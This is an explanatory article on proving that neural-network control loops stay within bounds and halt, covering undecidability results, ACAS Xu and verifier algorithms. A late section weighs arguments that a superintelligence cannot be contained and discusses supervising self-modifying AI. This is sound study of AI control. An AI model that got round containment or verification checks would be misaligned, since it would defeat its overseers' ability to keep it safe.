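# Proving that learning-enabled control systems stay within bounds and come to a halt

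## The control loop and the two properties to be proved

A control system, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, steers a process by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. In a learning-enabled control system, a trained model, usually a neural network, chooses at least some of the actions. Such networks now control drones, cars and legged robots, and researchers have trained one to set the doses of an antibiotic.

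A neural network is a long formula whose numerical weights come from fitting it to data. An engineer cannot tell from reading the weights what the network will do in a situation that no test has covered. Mathematical proof is one way to establish how it will behave there. The two properties to be proved are that the control system stays within stated limits and that it comes to a stop.

### The parts of the loop

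The *plant* is the process being controlled, such as an aircraft, a patient's bloodstream or a piece of software. A proof deals with the equations or rules that describe the plant. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the plant's condition at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The *controller* reads the state, or a measurement of it, and picks an action. The *control period* is the time from one action to the next. The plant and controller together form a *closed loop*, because the action changes the state and the new state is the controller's next input.

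*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the loop as x' = f(x, π(x)), where x is the state, π the network, f the plant and x' the state one period later. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) adds a disturbance to the plant and noise in the sensors, each within known limits. The loop has no settled name. "Neural feedback system" is common, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also lists "neural feedback loop" and "neural network control system".

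ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has all these parts. An early prototype used a large lookup table, which engineers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the resulting loop. The plant is a pair of aircraft. Once a second, one of 45 small networks takes the distance, angles and speeds as input and issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

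Most earlier work on these networks dealt with *open-loop* properties, which concern a single run of the network. One such property requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy it and still steer the aircraft into a collision, because avoiding collisions is a property of the closed loop, which also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns and what the network advises a second later.

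### A loop small enough to work by hand

The example that runs through the following sections has a state of one number. Its plant is

x' = 1.2x + u + w

where u is the controller's action and w a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. The state starts somewhere in [-1, 1]. With no control and no disturbance it grows by 20% a step, so a state of 1 passes 2 on the fourth step.

The controller is a network with two hidden neurons. Each applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero. The output is

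u = -0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(-x)

When x is positive, the second neuron gives zero and u is -0.7x. When x is negative, the first neuron gives zero, the second gives -x, and u is again -0.7x. The network therefore multiplies x by -0.7, and the closed loop is x' = 1.2x - 0.7x + w = 0.5x + w. Here is one run from x = 1 with w = 0.

| Step | State x | Action u | Next state | State at this step without a controller |
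|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | -0.35 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | -0.175 | 0.125 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.125 | -0.0875 | 0.0625 | 1.728 |

If the disturbance instead adds the full 0.1 at every step, the states are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on, approaching 0.2 rather than zero.

A network that simplifies this neatly is a toy example, but we can work out the right answers by hand. That makes it easy to see how far off a general method is when it has to work through the neurons without relying on the fact that they cancel out.

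### Staying within bounds

A system has *bounded behaviour* if its state always stays within a specified set, for every allowed starting state and every allowed disturbance. The claim can cover a fixed number of steps or all future time.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the fixed-time version as an "avoid" property. For every step t from 0 to the last step T, no state the loop can be in at step t may belong to the unsafe set for that step. The unsafe set can change from step to step to account for a moving obstacle. A fixed time suits a task with a natural end, such as a landing.

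Drug dosing has no obvious last step. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to set a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Too much of the drug damages the kidneys. They proved that, for any number of doses and at any time, the total concentration from all the doses stays at or below the safe limit, provided the gap between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. The plant is a simplified model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. The property rules out only overdose, so a controller that never gave any drug would also satisfy it.

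Proving a property for all time is much harder than proving it up to a fixed time. Methods that compute the possible states step by step add a small error at each step, and Sirman and colleagues point out that these errors compound until the result is useless. A proof for all time needs a different argument, usually a certificate, which is a function whose properties establish the result for every step at once.

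### Coming to a halt

A system *halts* if, from every allowed start and under every allowed disturbance, its state enters a second set, the *stopped set*, after finitely many steps and stays there.

Both halves of the definition matter, but common formal properties contain only one. The "reach" property of Akinwande and colleagues requires every starting state to lead into a goal set at some step up to T. Everett requires all the states to be in the goal set at the final step. Neither property restricts what happens afterwards, so a car that rolls through its parking space can satisfy either one.

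Whether the example halts depends on the choice of stopped set. Without disturbance, the loop halves its state at each step, so the run in the table converges to zero but never reaches it. That run never halts if "stopped" means x = 0 exactly, but it halts at step 2 if "stopped" means a narrow band such as |x| ≤ 0.25. With disturbance, a band is the only sensible choice, because even if the state reached zero, the next disturbance would move it away.

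Neither property implies the other. Suppose the bounds are [-1, 1] and the stopped set is |x| ≤ 0.25. The rule x' = -x sends 1 to -1 and back forever, so the state stays in bounds but never halts. A second rule sends every state with 0.25 < |x| ≤ 1 to 3, and every other state to 0. Starting from 1, the state moves to 3 and then to 0, where it stays, so it halts in two steps but leaves the bounds on the way. Without a controller, the plant in the running example starts at 1 and neither stays in bounds nor halts.

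If the stopped set is bounded, a system that has halted in it stays bounded from then on. The set "speed zero, inside the depot" is bounded, but "speed zero" alone is not, since a vehicle can stop anywhere along the road. If the stopped set also lies within the limits, only the steps before the halt still need checking. When all runs share a common deadline for halting, the proof then only has to cover a fixed number of steps instead of all future time.

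### Three things called halting

The word covers three different events, and a proof of one is no proof of the others.

In computer science, a computation halts when it ends. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) examines which AI systems are guaranteed to halt. A feed-forward network always halts because it passes data once through a fixed number of layers and so does a fixed amount of arithmetic. A language model that writes until it produces an end-of-text marker is not guaranteed to halt, so in practice software cuts it off after a set number of steps. An agent program that keeps calling the model until some result appears is again not guaranteed to halt. The paper proposes adding a step counter, or some other mechanism that forces the system into a stopped set as defined above, a set of final states that no input can make it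 leave.

For a machine, halting means coming to rest, which is quite different from its program ending. In the toy loop, if the controller's program ends and u stays at zero, any nonzero state starts growing by 20% a step again. A dosing controller has a similar problem, because the concentration from an oral dose keeps rising for a while after the controller gives the dose.

Robot makers distinguish several kinds of stop, following the standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and every joint brakes as fast as it can. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the arm can then deviate from its programmed path, so it can halt without staying in bounds. A category 1 stop keeps the arm powered and on its path until it stands still, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the drives powered afterwards, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. A powered machine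 can move again, and the EU's Machinery Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, addresses this by making the "stays there" half of the definition a legal requirement. If a stop leaves the actuators powered, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop condition. A stopped part must also not drift from its position unless the drift is harmless.

The third meaning is a switch to a safe state. Under the current wording of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes a delay that moved the start of these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 14 sets no deadline for the halt and does not define "safe state".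 A system cannot always stop safely, as with an aeroplane in mid-air. Reaching a safe state can also require movement, and the Machinery Regulation allows the remote supervisor of an autonomous machine to move it to a safe position.

The stopped-set definition can express any of the three, but someone has to specify the set. For a program, it contains the states in which execution has ended, and for a robot arm, those with zero joint speed. For a safe state, engineers have to choose conditions they are prepared to defend, using their judgement about the machine and its surroundings, because a proof cannot supply those conditions.

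### What a proof adds to testing

Both properties must hold for every allowed start, and even in the toy example the starts fill a whole interval. A test follows only one run from one start. As Everett notes, sampled runs can miss states that the system can reach.

Bak and Tran looked for failures in ACAS Xu that testing can miss. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from near misses within 500 feet to check whether any permitted starting state led to one, then replayed the cases they found on the original networks. They usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one, an aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

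For comparison, they ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, with a hundred batches for each of two situations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 failures on average. With the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained no failures even though the system was unsafe. The simulations also missed whole regions where failures occur. In the vertical case, no simulated failure had the avoiding aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.1.

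The same search can also prove that a system is safe. Bak and Tran restricted the avoiding aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved in about 32 minutes that no permitted starting state leads to a collision. The proof applies to a modified system that rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The original system, without rounding, could still fail.

How much to trust a verdict of "proved" depends on the method behind it. A method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs, which are hard to catch because when no tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether one exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that addresses this problem by planting counterexamples that the usual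 searches struggle to find, so a tool that reports "proved" on any of those instances has an error.

Most sound methods rely on *over-approximation*. Computing the exact set of states a loop can reach usually takes too much computation, so the method computes a larger set that is sure to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the real system can't reach one. In the toy loop without disturbance, starts in [-1, 1] lead after one step to states in [-0.5, 0.5]. If a method returns [-0.8, 0.8], that is enough to prove the state is below 1 after that step. It is not enough to prove the state is below 0.7, even though this is true, because the computed set includes states that never occur.

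A *complete* method, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Over-approximation alone is incomplete, and *FAME* (2026) describes the typical outcome as a "don't know" on a property that is true. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN can therefore return verified, falsified or unknown. For a network on its own, splitting the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one can restore completeness. Completeness is harder to achieve for closed loops. Bak and Tran's completeness theorem for their closed loop is weaker than the definition above, because it guarantees only that the method will find a failure of the original system or prove the property for the rounded one. No algorithm can be both sound and complete for control loops in general, where the plant may be any program.

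## What no algorithm can decide about halting and bounds

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every input, and *undecidable* otherwise. Whether a control loop halts and whether it stays within bounds are both undecidable in general, even when the plant does almost nothing and the controller is a small neural network. These results concern whole classes of systems, so a particular system may still have a short proof of either property.

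### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable. Suppose an algorithm H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "loops". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

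Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. It covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Take a program Q that has the property, and assume that a program which runs for ever without any output lacks it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write a new program that first runs M on w and afterwards behaves exactly like Q. If M stops, the new program has the property. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could recognise the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.)

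The theorem applies only to behaviour. An algorithm can easily check whether a program's text is under 100 lines long.

### A neural network that runs a program

These theorems apply even to a neural network in a loop, although a single pass through the network always finishes. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by showing how to turn any program into a control loop. They studied the *reachability problem*, which is to decide whether the loop can ever get from an allowed starting state into a given target set.

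Their programs run on a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer whose memory is two whole numbers that can grow without limit. It has four instructions: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter (leaving zero at zero), jump to a given line if a counter is zero, and stop. Two counters are enough to run any program, because a large number can store a long string of symbols in its digits. The halting problem for these machines is therefore undecidable too.

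The current line p and the counters a and b describe the machine at any moment, and Schilling and Zimmermann make them the state of the control loop. The network takes (p, a, b) and outputs their values one instruction later. The plant copies this output into the state, so x' = u, and each pass through the loop carries out one instruction.

Inside the network, each instruction has its own group of neurons, called a *gadget*. All the gadgets run at every step, but only the one for the current line should change anything. The gadget for line ℓ therefore needs a switch s that equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. One way to build it is

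s = ReLU(1 - ReLU(p - ℓ) - ReLU(ℓ - p))

The two inner terms add up to the distance between p and ℓ. Since both are whole numbers, s is 1 when the distance is zero and 0 when it is 1 or more. With this switch, the instructions for counter a are easy to write:

| Instruction at line ℓ | New p | New a |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to a | p + s | a + s |
| Subtract 1 from a | p + s | ReLU(a - s) |
| If a = 0, go to line m | p + s + (m - ℓ - 1)·ReLU(s - a) | a |

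When s is 0, every gadget returns the state unchanged. The network adds all the gadgets' outputs and subtracts the surplus copies of the old state. A program with k lines has k - 1 gadgets, because the "stop" line needs none. While the program is running, k - 2 of them are inactive, so the network subtracts k - 2 copies.

In a four-line example program, lines 0 and 1 each add 1 to a, line 2 jumps back to line 0 if a is zero, and line 3 stops. After one step from (0, 0, 0), the state is (1, 1, 0). The gadget for line 1 is then active and outputs (2, 2, 0), while the gadgets for lines 0 and 2 each return (1, 1, 0). The sum is (4, 4, 0). Subtracting two copies of (1, 1, 0) leaves (2, 2, 0), which is the correct next state. The table shows the whole run next to the run of a program whose line 1 subtracts 1 instead.

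| Step | Line 1 adds 1 | Line 1 subtracts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The first program reaches line 3 and stays there, because no gadget is active at a "stop" line and the network returns the state unchanged. The loop has halted in the sense defined earlier, with p = 3 as the stopped set. The second program repeats the same three states forever.

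Both properties are undecidable, because an algorithm that decided either one for every loop would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines. If the stopped set consists of the states at the "stop" line, the loop halts exactly when the program stops. If those states are unsafe, the loop stays within its bounds exactly when the program never stops.

The result holds even for very restricted systems. Schilling and Zimmermann need only three inputs and outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights, one starting state and a target that fixes a single output at a single value. A longer program requires wider layers, but not more of them. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the program. In that version, the layers from the first version sit side by side, and the data passes through them all in seven trips round the loop.

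It is easier to prove that a control loop reaches its target than to prove that it never will. If the loop does reach the target, running it from its starting state will eventually show this, but if it doesn't, watching the run will never settle the question. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this step-by-step search to whole sets of starting states for certain plants, including ones that switch between several linear rules. Given unlimited time, the search finds any violation of the bounds that exists, but it cannot show that there are none.

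### When the state cannot grow

The two-counter proof needs counters without an upper limit. If neither counter can pass 1,000, a program with k lines has at most k × 1,001² states, so it must stop or repeat a state within that many steps. Real machines also have limited ranges, but a bounded state does not make the questions decidable if it consists of exact real numbers, because a number between 0 and 1 can have infinitely many digits.

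Blondel, Bournez and colleagues use those digits as memory in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. They start from a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The symbols on each side of the reading position become the digits of a number between 0 and 1. If the symbols are 0 and 1, the encoding uses base 4 and writes them as the digits 0 and 2. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes 2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125. Any code of 0.5 or more begins with the symbol 1. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 removes that symbol and gives 0.125, the code for 0, 1.

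A *piecewise affine* map applies a linear rule plus a constant, both of which depend on the region the state is in. A ReLU network controlling a linear plant produces a map of this kind. According to *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016), reachability for piecewise affine maps is undecidable in two or more dimensions, though versions with limited time or limited precision are decidable. When the state is a single number between 0 and 1, the question was still open when *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) appeared, even for maps with only two pieces.

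Blondel and colleagues proved their main result for systems that multiply the state by a matrix and then clip every entry to the range from -1 to 1. After one step, every entry stays in that range. Yet no algorithm can decide for all such systems whether every run reaches exactly zero. A run that reaches zero stays there, so this is the halting question with zero as the stopped set. Halting can therefore be undecidable even when boundedness is certain. Some of these systems bring every run to zero by a common deadline, but no computable function of the number of state variables gives an upper limit on that deadline for all of them.

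These results also apply to neural networks. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, observed that ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x - 1) - 1 clips x to the range from -1 to 1, so a small ReLU network can reproduce the clipped systems. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a linear plant with a ReLU controller is *stable*, meaning that every run converges to the resting point and runs that start near it stay near it. Korda's method looks for certificates of stability and can try larger and larger ones, but the theorem implies that the user cannot compute a size limit at which to give up.

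The difficulty also arises without neural networks. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, proved that stability is undecidable for model predictive control, a common industrial method that repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out its first action. This holds even when the plan is one step long and the state provably stays in a box. Stability is also undecidable for smooth plants. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, used AI systems to settle a question that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold posed in 1976. No algorithm can decide, for all polynomial differential equations, whether runs that start near the resting point stay near it. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that convergence is undecidable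 too, even for polynomials of degree three. They also credit Blondel and Tsitsiklis with proving that no algorithm can decide whether all runs stay bounded in systems that switch between linear rules.

For the clipped systems, a search can confirm stability but may run for ever if the system is unstable. Blondel and colleagues first check that the system is stable near zero, then compute where the whole box goes after one step, two steps and so on. If the system is stable, the box eventually shrinks until clipping no longer matters, and the search ends with a proof.

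All these bounded constructions depend on perfect precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for 26 symbols in the base-4 code. A disturbance of 0.1, as in the running example, would obscure the third symbol, which contributes at most 2/64, and every symbol after it. Noise therefore ruins this encoding, but that does not prove that every noisy loop is decidable.

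### What remains decidable

An algorithm can decide whether any allowed input to a ReLU network leads to a forbidden output in a single pass. Once we fix the pattern of which neurons pass their input through and which output zero, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can check it for such an input. The network in the running example has two neurons and so at most four patterns to check, but a network with 300 neurons may have up to 2^300, or about 10^90.

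Schilling and Zimmermann credit Katz and colleagues with proving that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the original proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and found that the number of ReLU neurons drives the difficulty. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they showed that the problem stays hard even with a single layer and a single output. These are worst-case results, so many practical networks may be much easier.

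A system's behaviour over a fixed number of steps is also decidable if the plant is linear or piecewise affine. Ten trips round the control loop are equivalent to one pass through a network about ten times as deep, so the same case-by-case check works. Plants that follow nonlinear differential equations are harder to check, because their exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) instead computes an over-approximation of the reachable set for a 20-second ACAS Xu encounter.

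In principle, an algorithm can decide whether a digital controller with a finite model of its plant will ever halt or leave its bounds, because the system has only finitely many states. In practice, there are far too many to list. A state made up of three 64-bit numbers can take 2^192 values, or about 6 × 10^57. A computer that checked 10^18 of them per second would need about 2 × 10^32 years.

Checking a certificate can be decidable even when the underlying question is not. A Lyapunov function proves stability because its value falls along every run of the system. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that checking a candidate Lyapunov function made from a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A computer can therefore quickly confirm an error in a bad candidate once someone points it out, but no known method quickly approves every good one. The check may take a long time, but it always ends, whereas a search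 for a suitable function may never end.

Individual systems can be easier still. The running example is a ReLU network in a loop with a linear plant, and no general algorithm exists for loops of this kind. But its closed loop is x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| at most 0.1, so if |x| is at most 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 in size. This proves that the state never leaves [-1, 1], for every allowed start and every allowed disturbance.

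### The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. For containment, the paper requires a procedure that examines a program and its input, blocks the program if running it would harm humans, and allows it otherwise. The paper then describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program T and harms humans if T stops. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops, so such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

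This is the construction behind Rice's theorem, with harm as the property. To connect it to superintelligence, they also assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that containment is incomputable and that, at best, we must accept a small but positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful.

The theorem is correct, but it does not show that some harmful programs must get through, because it defines containment as blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. A checker could instead allow a program only after finding a proof that it is safe. If the proof method is sound and the definition of harm is right, no harmful program gets through, and the checker's only errors are blocking harmless ones. Such a checker could still be useless, since one that blocked everything would also let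 no harmful program through. Its usefulness depends on how many worthwhile programs have proofs that it can find.

A month after the paper appeared, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that an operating system is correctly implemented. The reply also rejects the assumption that an AI can run any program, because designers could build one that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

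The point about particular programs refutes the claim that no advanced AI could be proved safe. The point about design is weaker, because coding agents routinely write and run new programs. But each of those is still a particular program, and other software can inspect it, block it or stop it after a set time. CSER also accepts that complex programs can have unforeseen consequences, which is a serious practical risk whatever the theorems imply.

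One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the busy beaver problem, has since become a test of their argument. The problem is to find the most that a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can do before it halts, starting from a blank tape. It is undecidable in general. When they wrote, the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. They argued that judging a superintelligence would be harder than this.

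Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, then settled the five-state case. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and checked their proof with the proof assistant Coq. The longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, though each fixed size can have a solution, as Alfonseca and colleagues had noted. Even when a proof exists, it can be very hard to find. The five-state result was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and proving it took a large online collaboration.

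### Finite hardware and systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability remains a problem even though real computers are finite. The argument responds to Melo and colleagues, who rely on a similar restriction when they propose building AI from machines that always halt. It uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. If each structure stands for a hardware configuration, no algorithm can decide for every safety property whether it holds on all possible finite hardware.

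Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed configuration, although the search can be impractically long. An engineer normally has to certify one machine or a known range of models, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule that out. The theorem also allows proofs that avoid listing every state, like the one-line proof for the running example.

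The second part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. An update rule turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status through an update. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

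A controller that keeps rewriting itself can still be proved to stay in bounds, as a variation on the running example shows. Suppose the controller uses u = -g·x and picks a new g between 0.3 and 2.1 at every step. The loop becomes x' = (1.2 - g)x + w. The factor 1.2 - g lies between -0.9 and 0.9, so from any state in [-1, 1] the next state is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in size. The state therefore stays in bounds forever, even if the controller never stops changing. The theorem rules out an algorithm that can check every program under an update rule, but it doesn't rule out this single proof, which covers every version the controller can become.

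Gumbau Mezquita discusses this workaround too. If the system can make only certain changes, the theorem may no longer apply, but the system loses some of its ability to improve itself. Alternatively, the system can pause after each change until a verifier has checked the new version, which takes time.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI as the supervisor does not solve the problem, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor does not need to understand the system if the system must supply a proof with each proposed action. A small, fixed program can check the proof, no matter how capable the AI that wrote it is. Gumbau Mezquita lists this technique, known as proof-carrying code, among the practical options, but notes that the system cannot take a safe action whose proof is too complex for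 the checker.

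## Proving bounds on the network's output

A proof about a control loop has to cover every action the controller might output, so it usually starts with limits on the network's output. Engineers specify a *box* of inputs, a range for each input number. A verifier then computes limits that the output cannot exceed for any input in the box. The computation covers a single pass through the network and does not include the plant.

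In the running example, the box is x in [-1, 1]. Since u = -0.7x, the exact limits on u are -0.7 and 0.7, but a verifier has to compute them from the two ReLUs.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a range for each neuron's value, working forward from the ranges of the network's inputs. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, it uses the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the range.

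In the example, x and -x both range over [-1, 1], so each neuron's output lies in [0, 1]. The term -0.7·ReLU(x) then lies in [-0.7, 0], and 0.7·ReLU(-x) lies in [0, 0.7]. Their sum lies in [-0.7, 0.7], which is the network's exact output range.

That was lucky, because interval propagation treats the neurons as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same x. For example, the difference between the network's output and the linear rule -0.7x is e = u + 0.7x, which is always zero. Interval propagation adds [-0.7, 0.7] to [-0.7, 0.7] and gets [-1.4, 1.4]. To reach 1.4, x would have to be -1 in the first term and 1 in the second. In a deep network, this overestimation builds up from layer to layer.

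The LinearizeNN benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* checks whether the output of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays within a margin of a linear formula.

### Straight-line bounds on each ReLU

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on its input. It encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. Let z be the number entering the ReLU, with z between l and h. If l and h have the same sign, the ReLU either passes z through or outputs zero over the whole range. The neuron is then *stable* and needs no approximation. If the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the neuron is *unstable*, and the bounds are

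αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z - l)/(h - l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative.

Both neurons in the example have l = -1 and h = 1, so ReLU(-x) is at most 0.5 - 0.5x and ReLU(x) is at least αx. An upper bound on u needs the upper line for ReLU(-x), whose weight is positive, and the lower line for ReLU(x), whose weight is negative:

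u ≤ -0.7αx + 0.7(0.5 - 0.5x) = (-0.7α - 0.35)x + 0.35

A straight line over an interval is highest at one end, here at x = -1, where the bound is 0.7 + 0.7α. Setting α = 0 gives 0.7, the exact maximum, while α = 1 gives 1.4, a valid bound but twice as large as necessary. Since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a program can search for the α that gives the tightest one without risking a false proof.

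The best α depends on the quantity being bounded. Adding 0.7x to both sides gives a bound on the error, e ≤ (0.35 - 0.7α)x + 0.35. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives 0.7, while α = 0.5 cancels the slope and gives 0.35. That is a quarter of the interval bound, but still above the true value of zero.

For deeper networks, Li and colleagues describe a procedure that works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It then substitutes the formula for the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. Each line needs a range for z, and running the same procedure on every hidden neuron gives the tightest ranges. One backward run takes about as much computation as finding a gradient, the basic operation in training a network.

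### Exact encodings

Other methods describe each ReLU exactly. *Mixed-integer programming* gives each unstable neuron a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and writes y = ReLU(z) as four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z - l·(1 - a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. An optimisation program then searches for the largest output over all inputs and switch settings. If the switches could take fractional values, y could rise as far as the upper line of the linear relaxation. Restricting them to whole numbers therefore makes the method exact, but it also makes it slow, because n unstable neurons have up to 2^n settings.

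*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) combines logical search with arithmetic. An SMT solver picks a case for each ReLU, either passing z or outputting zero, and checks whether any input fits all the choices. When some choices contradict each other, many solvers record the conflict so they never try that combination again.

According to Li and colleagues, both approaches typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs) and parallel computation. Faster tools still use some of their techniques. The verifier NeuralSAT combines recorded conflicts with quick approximate bounds, and α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks.

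### Branch-and-bound

*Branch-and-bound* tightens approximate bounds by splitting an undecided problem in two and bounding each part. In the example, a split at x = 0 makes both neurons stable, so the bound in each half is u = -0.7x itself. Its maximum is 0 for x in [0, 1] and 0.7 for x in [-1, 0]. The larger value, 0.7, is exact and requires no choice of α. The error e is exactly zero in both halves.

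A verifier can also split on a neuron by assuming z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other. Once it has split every unstable neuron in a ReLU network, the network is linear in each branch, so the process must end.

The bounds in each branch should make use of the assumption behind it. In the branch where the first neuron of the example passes its input, x ≥ 0 and the error simplifies to e = 0.7·ReLU(-x), which is at most 0.35 - 0.35x. Over the whole box this line reaches 0.7, but it does so at x = -1, which is outside the branch. Since x ≥ 0 inside the branch, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid there:

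e ≤ 0.35 + (β - 0.35)x

Choosing β = 0.35 lowers the bound from 0.7 to 0.35 without separately calculating which inputs belong to the branch. Splitting the second neuron as well lowers it to zero. α,β-CROWN is named after its two sets of adjustable numbers, α and β.

### The α,β-CROWN algorithm

α,β-CROWN tries the cheapest steps first. Suppose the claim is that e ≤ 0.1 for every x in [-1, 1].

1. **Search for a counterexample.** The program starts from many inputs and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the claim. It pulls any input that leaves the box back inside. Here it finds nothing, because e is always zero. For the false claim u ≤ 0.6, it would move towards x = -1, where u = 0.7, and stop with the verdict "falsified".
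2. **Bound the whole box once.** The best linear bound on e is 0.35. That is more than 0.1, so this step is inconclusive. For the claim u ≤ 0.8, this step would be enough, because α = 0 gives a bound of 0.7.
3. **Split.** Splitting at x = 0 gives a bound of zero in both halves, and the program returns "verified". On a harder problem, it discards each piece on which the bounds prove the claim, splits the others again and continues to look for counterexamples.

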